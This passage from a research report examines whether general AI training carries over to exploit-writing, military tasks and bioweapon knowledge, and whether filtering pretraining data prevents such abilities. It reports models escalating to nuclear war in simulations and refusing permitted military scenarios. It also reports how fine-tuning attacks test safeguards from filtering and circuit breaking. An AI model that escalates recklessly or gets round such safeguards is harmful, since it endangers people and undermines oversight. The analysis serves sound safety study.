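| Claude Opus 5 | 52.4% | 94% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 99% |

The last column rises much more gently than the one before it. Someone who saw only complete exploits would think Opus 4.6 had almost no relevant ability, even though it may have been completing most of the individual stages.

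ExploitBench provides direct evidence of this effect. Its grader gives credit for each of 16 capabilities on the way to a complete exploit. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 captured 5.56 of them on average and Opus 5 captured 10.14, less than twice as many. Yet Opus 4.8 produced only 2 complete exploits in 410 attempts, while Opus 5 produced 99. The AI Security Institute's range shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Mythos Preview completed only six more steps on average than Opus 4.6, but that was enough to raise the rate of complete attacks from zero to three in ten.

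A threshold can't explain the whole increase in exploits, however. If Mythos Preview's 181 Firefox exploits also came from 250 attempts, its failure rate at each of the ten stages would be about 3 percent, down from about 40 percent for Opus 4.6. That is a smaller change than the exploit counts imply, but a thirteenfold drop in errors within a few months still needs an explanation.

The stages also probably differ in difficulty. On ExploitBench, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues found "capability cliffs", stages where most models stop. Every model they tested could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could reliably get past one defence. A cliff might mean that the stage needs much more of the same general skill, or that it needs a specific skill, which a model would learn most easily by practising it.

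### Claude Opus 5 as a test case

Opus 5 is the best available evidence on what general improvement can do alone, because Anthropic's denial of direct cyber training is much clearer for this model than for Mythos Preview. The table compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, which it replaced, and with Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest cyber model at the time. The last column shows how much of the gap between those two models' scores Opus 5 closed. Anthropic ran all the tests with the models' safeguards switched off.

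| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model caused a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| ExploitBench: average capabilities captured, of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox: complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench: long simulated operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
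| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top score | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Opus 5 almost matched Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, which the first row mostly measures. It closed less of the gap on tasks that required finishing an exploit or carrying out a long operation. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, general improvement can produce nearly all of the best model's skill at finding vulnerabilities and much of its skill at exploiting them. Producing 131 working browser exploits without security training would have seemed very unlikely at the start of 2026, when the company's best model produced two in several hundred attempts.

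The table's OSS-Fuzz figure for Opus 4.8 is doubtful. In Anthropic's June system card, Opus 4.8 crashed 61.5 percent of targets, but in the July card it crashed 38.5 percent on what appears to be the same test. With the higher figure, the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is 18 percentage points instead of 41. Opus 5's share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 hardly changes, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 scored almost the same.

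The AI Security Institute tested early checkpoints of Opus 5 and concluded that they performed about as well as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 on its cyber ranges. Opus 5 completed one range, "The Last Ones", in 8 of 10 attempts. On a newer range with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, although on average it completed fewer steps than the two Mythos models. On a simulated industrial control system, it completed more steps than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, the only model to finish that range. These results confirm that the skill is real but not where it came from, because the institute had no role in the training.

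Opus 5 could have received security training indirectly, through synthetic data. Anthropic used synthetic data from other models, which it does not name. If a Mythos model wrote some of the coding sessions, and those sessions reflected how it looks for flaws in a program, Opus 5 could have picked up part of the skill by imitation, without anyone choosing a security task. Anthropic's statement could then be true even if Opus 5's skill depended on another model's practice.

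The remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 can support either side. Anthropic judged the two comparable in AI research, and Opus 5 was ahead on some general tests. If general ability alone determined skill at writing exploits, Opus 5 should have been roughly as good, but it produced 90 fewer in the Firefox test. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes Opus 5's weakness in cyber offence partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training, which would imply that Mythos 5 had some.

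But Mythos 5 is probably also a larger model, and size may help most on the longest and most difficult tasks. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the next release, Mythos 5.1, still substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests. General improvement doesn't automatically bring much of this skill. Sonnet 5, another model that Anthropic says probably received no targeted cyber training, completed no exploits on ExploitBench and only 3.3 percent of the long simulated operations.

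### What "not explicitly" leaves open

The statement about Mythos Preview is narrower than the one about Opus 5. Just after describing the model's exploits, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic did not explicitly train it to have "these capabilities". That would be true even if Anthropic had trained the model extensively to find and patch vulnerabilities and had left out only exploitation, so the statement does not rule out training on other security tasks.

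Anthropic's earlier statements make the second reading plausible. When it described its work on Sonnet 4.5, it promised to keep improving its models' defensive skills. It singled out patching as an ability that focused research could strengthen, since only 15 percent of Sonnet 4.5's patches matched the human versions when Claude itself judged them. With those plans in October 2025, Anthropic probably would not have removed all training for these skills from its most ambitious model a few months later. By July 2026 it had evidently removed that training from Opus 5, or had at least stopped choosing tasks to build those skills.

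Training a model to patch vulnerabilities could well teach it to attack too. Checking a patch means testing whether the flaw can still cause harm, and the most convincing test is to try to trigger it. A grader for such tasks would naturally reward a model for demonstrating the flaw before repairing it. Triggering a flaw is still far from building a complete exploit, as Opus 4.6 showed, but patching and exploiting begin with the same steps.

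Ordinary coding data also exposes a model to security problems. If just one in a thousand of the 12.1 million pull requests in Singhal and colleagues' midtraining study repaired a security flaw, the data would contain about 12,000 examples of such flaws and their fixes. A developer that trained on this data could truthfully say it had never chosen security as a subject.

Anthropic has some reason to prefer the explanation that its models' cyber skills were a by-product. It had said publicly that it avoided training its models for offence, and a company that deliberately trained a model to break into browsers would face harder questions than one that discovered the ability while trying to improve the model's coding. A surprising ability also makes a model seem more impressive. But a false statement would be risky, because many employees would know it was false, and customers and governments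 rely on the documents the company publishes about its models. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have volunteered that they trained particular models on cyber tasks, although the training they disclosed was for finding or fixing flaws, which is the easiest kind to admit.

Mythos Preview was most likely a strong coding model that had some practice at finding and patching flaws, and became reliable enough at the later stages of an exploit for its success rate to rise sharply. This explanation fits Anthropic's wording, the earlier work on Sonnet 4.5, and the large share of the skill that appeared in Opus 5. Direct training on exploitation would explain the unusual size of the lead more simply, and outsiders can't rule out such training from what they can observe.

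The case that cyber skills were a by-product is strongest for finding vulnerabilities. A developer that trains a model to repair software well should expect it to become good at spotting security flaws too, even if that isn't the goal, and should test for this before release. Whether the model can also exploit those flaws is harder to predict from its coding scores. Opus 4.6 was a strong programmer but almost always failed at this, and within two months Anthropic had a model that seems to have usually succeeded.

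## Do gains in commercial models carry over to military tasks?

Cyber operations probably benefit more from commercial training than most military work, because they resemble ordinary programming and success is easy to check. Other military tasks vary widely in how far they share these advantages. Writing a weekly supply report is much like an office manager's work. But there are few public photographs for training a system to find missile launchers under camouflage nets, and an opponent is trying to fool it.

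The table separates five kinds of task. Its entries are rough judgments. *Doctrine* means official guidance on how armed forces organise and fight.

| Task | Nearest commercial work | Can a grader check success? | Is the data public? | Basis for the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff work and logistics | Office work, very close | Mostly | Rules and formats often, unit records no | Military use, without a controlled test |
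| Intelligence analysis of text | Research reports, close | Facts yes, forecasts late or never | Doctrine and news yes, intelligence no | Tests on public doctrine, analogy for secret reports |
| Recognising objects in sensor images | Photographs close, radar and infrared distant | Yes, once experts have labelled the images | Some satellite images, few of weapons | Analogy |
| Operational planning | Business planning, loosely similar | Only in exercises and simulations | Doctrine and history yes, current plans no | Simulated scenarios |
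| Control of vehicles or weapons | Self-driving cars and robots, not office agents | Partly, in simulators | Very little | Analogy |

### How general models reached the armed forces

The Pentagon began with models built for narrow jobs. In 2017 it launched Project Maven with Google, Palantir and other companies to pick out people and objects in satellite images and drone footage. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), describes how this work led to the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of military data and helps commanders choose targets.

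In July 2025 the Pentagon chose OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build prototype agents from their general models. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a portal that staff use for unclassified work. Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that the portal had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT had first gone through months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

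The Pentagon also wants general models on its classified networks. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and five others. The military already used Anthropic's Claude models for classified work, but Anthropic is not on the list because it had insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes", and in March 2026 it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

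Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the DOD's classified AI work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies' models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said work on the Maven Smart System had moved months earlier, and that its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude.

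Michael is a party to the dispute, and Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* reports that Pentagon staff and contractors had said they considered Anthropic's tools superior and were reluctant to give them up. Still, Claude would have been difficult to replace within months if these systems had depended on long military training that only Claude had received. More likely, what makes the systems military is mostly the data and software around the model, which any strong general model can learn to use.

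Some government versions have extra training. When Anthropic introduced Claude Gov in 2025, it said these models refuse less often when handling classified material and understand intelligence documents better. People outside the company don't know how much of that came from targeted data and how much from relaxing the refusals that Anthropic trains into its public models.

### Staff work and logistics

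The evidence for transfer is most direct here because people already use general models for this work. Captain Ryan Hetrick leads a Pentagon task force that builds AI tools with military units. In November 2026, he said that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15 (MeriTalk, *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*). Another agent, for officials working on the World Cup, cut the time for an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These are the builder's own figures, and they don't include how long people spent checking the results or how many mistakes they found.

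The Army also has a chatbot that recruiters can use to look up which waiver an applicant needs. The model has to find the right passage in a collection of approved procedures and apply it, so it does not need to have learned Army policy beforehand. Commercial models do the same with a company's expense rules, and developers already buy many tasks that train this skill.

One official complained to Vincent of getting as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. Hetrick's team builds agents there, so these limits may depend on the user. If the official's estimate is roughly right, better tools would help this official far more than a model with better military knowledge.

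Logistics is a little less open than ordinary office work. A Broadcom sales executive gave MeriTalk the example of an AI system that has access to maintenance schedules, supplies, equipment readiness and deployments, and is asked which units will struggle over the next 60 days. The system would have to combine several files to answer, and the answer would be very useful to an enemy. A data vendor could invent tasks of this kind fairly easily, but tasks built from real records would need annotators with security clearances, even if no single record was especially sensitive.

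### Doctrine and intelligence reports

Public doctrine allows a fairer comparison between general models and models with military training. For *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) collected 8,119 documents from American military and government websites. They filtered these to about 107 million tokens and used them to continue pretraining Qwen3-8B-Base, an Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned it on 255,000 questions and answers that models had generated from doctrine and ten years of defence news, and finished with preference training.

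The test has 973 multiple-choice questions and 2,638 open questions. Park and colleagues drew them from passages they had kept out of the training data.

| Model | Known military training | Multiple choice | Open questions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | None | 72.0% | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.3% | 55.2 |
| Salute-LLM, 8B | Doctrine and defence news | 86.0% | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 78.1% | 62.8 |
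| GPT-5 | None | 92.2% | 72.3 |

Military training made the small model, Salute-LLM, better than a general model almost four times its size. The training closed about 70 percent of the multiple-choice gap between the base model and GPT-5, or about 60 percent when measured from Qwen3-8B, which has had ordinary post-training. But GPT-5 still made only a little over half as many errors as Salute-LLM, and OpenAI has not disclosed giving it any military training.

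The test may favour both of these models. GPT-5 filtered the questions for quality and rejected those whose answer key it marked as wrong, so the remaining keys agree with its judgment. Salute-LLM was trained on questions generated by the same process. Five practitioners at a defence company audited 400 questions and accepted all of them, which makes serious faults in the questions less likely but doesn't remove either advantage. Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence company, provided 96 percent of the funding and employs three of the researchers.

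GPT-5's score is also weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. The doctrine is on public websites, so GPT-5's pretraining data probably included much of it. The score may mostly reflect a larger model's ability to remember pretraining text, and training on the coding and office tasks that developers buy may have contributed little.

The start-up EdgeRunner AI got a result more favourable to military training. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records made from military documents and websites, aiming for a model that runs on a laptop without a network connection. They compared it with GPT-5 on four sets of questions, at three levels of reasoning effort each. EdgeRunner's model scored higher in 3 of the 12 comparisons and lower in 2, with no statistically significant difference in the other 7.

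The ties are weak evidence for the company's claim of parity. On the 142-question cyber test, EdgeRunner's model made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5 at medium effort, but the result counted as a tie because the standard error was 56 points. On the largest test, with 5,000 questions, the two models' error counts differed by only about 5 percent in either direction. The clearest differences were at high effort, where EdgeRunner's model made about 35 percent fewer errors on infantry questions and about 70 percent more on questions for combat medics.

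That contrast is consistent with transfer. Battlefield medicine shares most of its knowledge with civilian medicine, for which developers have bought a lot of data, while infantry tactics have no civilian equivalent. But the infantry test has only 180 questions, and the company keeps all four test sets secret. AI also helped write every set except the cyber one, through the same process that produced the training data.

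Scale AI had taken a similar approach with Defense Llama, which it announced in November 2024. The company fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 on doctrine, the laws of war and Pentagon policy. The product is evidence that Scale AI saw demand for such training, but it doesn't show how well the training works.

None of this tests intelligence analysis directly. An analyst compares conflicting reports, judges which source may be lying, and estimates what an opponent will do. A commercial model gets related practice from research tasks where websites give conflicting information, so it should be able to summarise intercepted messages or find contradictions between reports. Training it to forecast is harder, because the correct answer may not be known for years, if ever.

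Secrecy also disrupts the usual way of improving commercial models. OpenAI's contractors can read ChatGPT conversations and mark what went wrong, but they can't do this with a classified report. Anyone who writes corrected answers needs a security clearance as well as the expertise. A developer may therefore never learn which kinds of mistakes its model makes most often on classified work.

### Objects in sensor images

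The longest record of purpose-made military data comes from images. To train a detector, annotators draw a box around each vehicle or building and name it. The Intercept reported in 2019 that Google had obtained some of Maven's labels through the crowdsourcing company Figure Eight, whose workers marked objects in pictures without knowing what the labels were for. Crowdsourcing can work for cars, trees and buildings, which anyone recognises, but it would not work for telling two types of air defence radar apart.

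The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite images for the US government, took over Maven's image analysis in 2023. It later awarded a labelling contract worth about $700 million to Enabled Intelligence, a company that employs annotators with security clearances. The contract is very large for one agency, but it equals less than three months of Mercor's gross sales at the November 2026 rate. Commercial developers can therefore spend far more on data than the agency does, though they spend hardly any of it on satellite images like the ones the agency interprets.

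The agency evidently did not expect commercial models to recognise military objects well enough without new labels. It made that decision before the general models of 2025 and 2026 came out, which are much better with images. A model like o3, which could often work out where a photograph was taken, might describe a satellite picture of a port quite well.

Gains in commercial models may carry over less well to radar and infrared images. Maven now uses both because they work through cloud and darkness, but a vehicle in a radar image looks like a cluster of bright points. Public training data contains few such images with military labels. Practice in other fields did little to improve GURU's small models on logic puzzles, which were unfamiliar to them, and radar images may be a similar case. This analogy deserves only moderate confidence because it compares text puzzles with images.

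Even an accurate detector is difficult to use when its targets are rare. Suppose an analyst searches a million image tiles, of which 100 contain a missile launcher. A detector that finds 95 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the empty tiles will find 95 launchers and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in a hundred will be real. To make half the alerts real, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000, which would require training it on a huge variety of empty tiles.

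An enemy can also change what a model has to recognise. If a detector recognises launchers by their shape, the enemy can cover them or build decoys. Last year's labels may then train the detector to look for the wrong thing. Commercial training rarely involves an opponent like this, although fraud detection and cybersecurity come close.

### Operational planning

Scale AI worked on Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that uses AI agents to help plan operations at the American commands for the Pacific and Europe. An advertisement for the company's e-book, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, promises 36 percent faster planning. This is a sales claim, since the advertisement does not explain how the speed was measured or whether the plans were any good.

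In a US Air Force experiment in autumn 2025 called DASH 3, six companies and one Air Force team built tools to solve problems such as planning an air strike or moving aircraft away from a damaged base. American, Canadian and British personnel attempted the same kinds of problem. According to *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an account from the US military's media service, DVIDS, people took about 19 minutes and 48 percent of their plans were viable. The tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable.

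The comparison is between the best of several tools and the human participants as a whole. Moise (2026) explains in *Armata SUA trece la nivelul următor*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Breaking Defense, that the Air Force also deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. Everyone received the same 20 pages of background, with unclassified data in place of the real data. The colonel in charge said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

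DASH 3 is a military test, but it may not show whether gains in commercial models carry over to military tasks. Neither account says whether the tools used general language models. A program written specifically to calculate fuel, distance and timing could do well on many of these problems without one.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did test general models, using 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names removed so that models would be less likely to recognise the conflicts. Each model recommended a course of action. Three of the nine models then scored every answer, including their own, using checklists from experts in military law that covered both tactics and the laws of war. The table shows the results for five models. Tactical scores run from 0 to 1, and legal compliance is the share of legally constrained decisions that kept to the law.

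| Model | Tactics, open ground | Tactics, cities | Legal compliance | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.91 | 0.74 | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.71 | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.33 | 0.11 | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The models that are strongest at commercial work also did best here, as we would expect if commercial gains carried over. Li and colleagues also found that models broke the law less often when they reasoned step by step before answering. Developers built this ability largely with mathematics and code, so it is a fairly good example of commercial training that helps with a military problem.

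However, the three judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude and GPT took the top two places, and DeepSeek did best among the open models. Models often rate answers like their own more highly, and the checklists may not have removed that bias. The very large gap between Claude and the smallest model is surely real, but the order of the leading models is doubtful.

All the models did worse in cities than on open ground, and worse when one side was much stronger than the other. Li and colleagues suspect that the models had read more about conventional wars between states than about insurgencies. That would fit the pattern that models transfer best to subjects their pretraining covered well. But city fighting is also harder for people, so the drop does not by itself show a gap in the data.

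Even with a 92 percent compliance rate, a plan containing ten decisions with legal limits would be entirely lawful only 43 percent of the time, assuming the decisions were independent. When Li and colleagues compressed the small Llama model to 4-bit numbers, as one might to fit it on a field device, its compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 percent. EdgeRunner's larger model also stores most of its weights in 4 bits and still answered doctrine questions well, so compression does not always cause such damage. The effect may depend on the model's size, or compression may impair legal judgment more than factual recall.

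Models with similar commercial scores can also behave very differently in a crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear confrontations between GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini, scored on an escalation scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. All the models threatened to use nuclear weapons. Claude escalated as far as about 850. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, but only because the simulation added random accidents to its choices of 950 and 725. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once, by the fourth turn.

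No coding or office benchmark would have predicted these differences. They may come from how each developer trains its models to behave, or from small details of the simulation. In either case, a military planner could not assume that next year's model will show more restraint because it is better at office tasks.

Training models to plan military operations better would require a good way to grade their plans, and none exists. A war happens once, so nobody knows how the plans that commanders rejected would have turned out. Developers could run thousands of attempts in a wargame, but the model would then learn whatever the game's designers believed about war. If the game underestimated how quickly an enemy adapts, the model would probably find plans that succeed only because of that error. Reviewers can check routes, fuel and legal limits more reliably, so commercial training should help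 most with those parts of a plan.

### Control of vehicles and weapons

Language models so far have a small role in this work, between the commander and the machine. In January 2026 two Pentagon organisations opened a $100 million contest for technology that directs groups of drones. One successful team, led by the software company Applied Intuition, plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken orders into instructions that a computer can read, according to Toh and Ayoub. Commercial models are already very good at this kind of translation, but other software would have to fly the drones.

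Flying requires corrections many times a second. On a gaming laptop, the small models in WARBENCH took an average of 17 to 31 seconds to reach a decision, and even the compressed versions met a five-second limit in fewer than 15 percent of scenarios. A larger model in a data centre may be faster, but an enemy can jam the connection.

Developers can train control software in a simulator that registers crashes and missed targets, but the simulator has to resemble the battlefield. American start-ups sent Ukraine autonomous drones that made many errors and failed under fairly basic jamming. Their failure is a warning about moving from tests to war, but because the drones did not depend on today's language models, it is weak evidence about whether gains in commercial models carry over to military tasks.

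The Air Force still expects to spend $8.9 billion between 2025 and 2029 on drones that fly alongside crewed aircraft. Most of that presumably pays for aircraft rather than data, but the Pentagon is clearly not relying on office agents to develop the ability to fly. The most similar commercial systems are self-driving cars and robots, and we can judge only by analogy whether their skills carry over to combat.

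Company policy is another limit. OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Translating a commander's order for a drone swarm may be allowed if a person still decides what to attack. A developer that follows such a rule also has little reason to buy training data for weapons control.

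### The objection to commercial models

A model can be good at a military task and still be a poor choice for it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objected to the Pentagon's 2025 agreements on these grounds. She argued that commercial models pose much greater safety and security risks than models built for military use. The agreements were reached much faster than proper testing allows, and she thought the models would probably fail the military's standards for critical systems.

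She also objected to the control that companies keep over their models. Her example was Grok, which praised Hitler after xAI changed its standing instructions. If a company can change a model's views this easily, an adversary who gains access might do the same.

The Pentagon defends its use of commercial models mostly on grounds of capability and choice. Michael told Vincent that the leading model changes every month, so a military that relies on one supplier may fall behind. Having several suppliers also protects it if one withdraws. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which supplies open models, argues instead that such models improve security because users can inspect and modify them, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. A military can run an open model on its own computers and prevent the developer from changing it, but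 nobody can yet find every harmful behaviour by reading a model's billions of parameters.

A stronger reply is that purpose-built language models still depend on commercial ones. Salute-LLM started from an Alibaba model, EdgeRunner's from an OpenAI model and Defense Llama from a Meta model, so each may have inherited faults from commercial pretraining. Doctrine alone would not provide enough text to train one from scratch. Olmo 3's pretraining used about 55,000 times as much text as Park and colleagues' whole collection. Khlaaf's comparison is more persuasive for narrow systems, such as an image detector that a military can train on data it controls and test on the one job it has to do.

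So commercial progress can also reach the military indirectly. Each better open model gives companies like EdgeRunner a better starting point, even for tasks the original model does badly.

In court, the government has used an argument much like Khlaaf's against Anthropic. A federal court in California ruled for the company in August 2026, but in September the appeals court in Washington upheld a separate order excluding it. The judges accepted that Anthropic could influence Claude because it trained the model and could in theory update it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). They also found it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to help during an operation, since Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion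 Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

Much of this reasoning would apply to any company that trains and updates its own models. In WARBENCH, GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude did. All three closed models refused scenarios connected with the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. Developers presumably train these refusals for public use, and the refusals carry over to military work along with the useful skills.

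Careful testing could reveal such problems before a model reaches a command post, but the Pentagon has limited staff for it. Its Responsible AI Division had filled 3 of its 10 positions in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 steps in its plan were unfinished in April, according to a government audit described in The Vanguard USA's *GAO*. Over roughly the same period, the time new suppliers needed to join secret networks fell from 18 months or more to under three months, according to companies that Republic World cites. Faster approval gives the military newer models but less time to find out which military tasks they can do.

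## Can a developer prevent an ability by withholding its data?

Developers usually deal with a dangerous ability by training the model to refuse certain requests and by blocking suspicious ones, which leaves the ability in place. If targeted data creates abilities, leaving that data out might stop them from forming. A developer can decline to buy training tasks in a field, filter text about the field out of the pretraining data, or train the model afterwards to do worse at chosen tasks.

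Declining to buy tasks costs nothing, but it is the weakest of these measures. Pretraining still includes text about the field, and training on tasks from other fields may bring out what the model learned from that text. In the GURU experiments, the small model would have improved at mathematics even if mathematics tasks had been withheld, although withholding logic tasks would have kept it poor at zebra puzzles. Claude Opus 5 is a more worrying case because it became good at writing browser exploits, even though Anthropic says it did not deliberately train the model on cyber tasks.

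### How a pretraining filter works

The most detailed public account of a filter is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. The researchers wanted a model that knew little about biological weapons. Working with real weapons information would have been dangerous, so they filtered out "proxy" knowledge, meaning fairly harmless facts about viruses and laboratory methods related to what a weapon maker would need.

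The pretraining collection had about 410 million documents, far too many for people or a large model to read, so the filter starts with a list of technical terms. A language model picked these out of 15,231 papers on the unwanted subjects, and a second check cut the list to 6,178 terms. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them, which was 8.42 percent of the collection.

A developer can delete everything the list flags or pass it to a *classifier*, a small model that scores how likely each document is to be about the unwanted subject. The team trained its classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. The filter removes documents that score above a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold removes more of the unwanted material but also more useful text.

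The word list alone caught 98 percent of the unwanted documents in the team's tests. But when the test included ordinary web pages, only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were unwanted. The list contains terms such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly" (an abnormally small head in a baby), so it could easily flag a public health leaflet.

The list probably does much worse on real pretraining text, where unwanted documents are rarer than in the tests. When the team removed only documents that the classifier scored above 0.5, that came to 0.94 percent of the collection. If that is roughly the true share of unwanted documents, about 31 million of the documents flagged by the list, or eight in nine, were harmless. The team usually set the threshold much lower, at about 0.01, to let fewer unwanted documents through.

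Running both stages of the filter added less than 1 percent to the training compute. Correcting a mistake takes more compute, because a developer who later finds that the filter missed something has to pretrain the model again.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The table compares the model trained on unfiltered data with two trained on filtered data. For one, the researchers filtered with the word list throughout training, and for the other they added the classifier in the last phase, which spared some useful scientific text.

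| Test | No filter | Word list only | Classifier added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biological threats, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |

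Guessing would score 25 percent on the first two tests. In the second, the prompt doesn't list the four options together, and the researchers check which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Both filtered models scored close to chance on this test. When the prompt listed the options, they beat chance by 9 or 10 points, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model.

Some of that remainder may come from skill at taking tests. On the original set of questions, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. The team removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain.

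The general scores hardly changed, apart from a seven-point rise on LAMBADA that is probably mostly noise. The study reports two different scores for the unfiltered model on that test, 47.1 and 51.9 percent.

These results concern facts that fit into a short question. Making a weapon also takes laboratory skill and a lot of troubleshooting, which the questions don't measure. The models were weak by commercial standards, because the team stopped adding training once the unfiltered model answered half of the original threat questions correctly.

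The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to learning the removed material after the team trained them on papers of the kind it had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much training, probably because they mostly suppress knowledge the model still has, while a filtered model has to learn it for the first time.

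But the filtered models could still use information that someone gave them. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary. Many commercial models can now search the web, so they may find much of what a filter kept out of their training data.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could read the documents without a model's help. This is fairly convincing if the model is weak and only repeats what it finds, but less so if the model is strong enough to compare twenty papers and explain them to someone who couldn't have understood any of them.

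A method called *circuit breaking* did stop models from using the summaries. It trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a chosen subject. Filtering and circuit breaking worked better together than separately, though no combination resisted every attack the team tried.

The team also tried to teach a model false biology. This mostly failed, and further training on the false documents often raised scores on the threat questions. The team suspects the text made the model more familiar with biological language, which helped it guess.

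### Anthropic's filter for weapons information

Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered text. They describe the models only as medium-sized.

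At the chosen threshold, the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the model's advantage over chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, the 33 percent reduction that Anthropic reports. Its performance did not drop significantly on tests of prose, code, general knowledge, mathematics, and ordinary chemistry and biology.

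The drop is well outside the margin of error, but it amounts to three more wrong answers per hundred. The unfiltered model also had little relevant knowledge. By the same measure, the two *Deep Ignorance* filters removed 42 and 50 percent of the advantage on multiple-choice questions. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ, but the effect may be larger partly because O'Brien's team deliberately erred toward removing too much data.

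Chen, Tucker and their colleagues also found that a classifier can look better in testing than it is in use. On test documents written by models, a classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly more accurate than a much smaller one. The larger one was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they tried it as a second check after the small one. Filtering this way slightly raised the model's score on weapons questions instead of lowering it. They suspect that real pretraining documents differed too much from the model-written ones.

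Some developers already filter their training data. In its documentation for the open model it released in August 2025, OpenAI describes filtering the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, complained to Fortune that AI companies are too secretive for anyone to know how much they filter.

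### Finer filters

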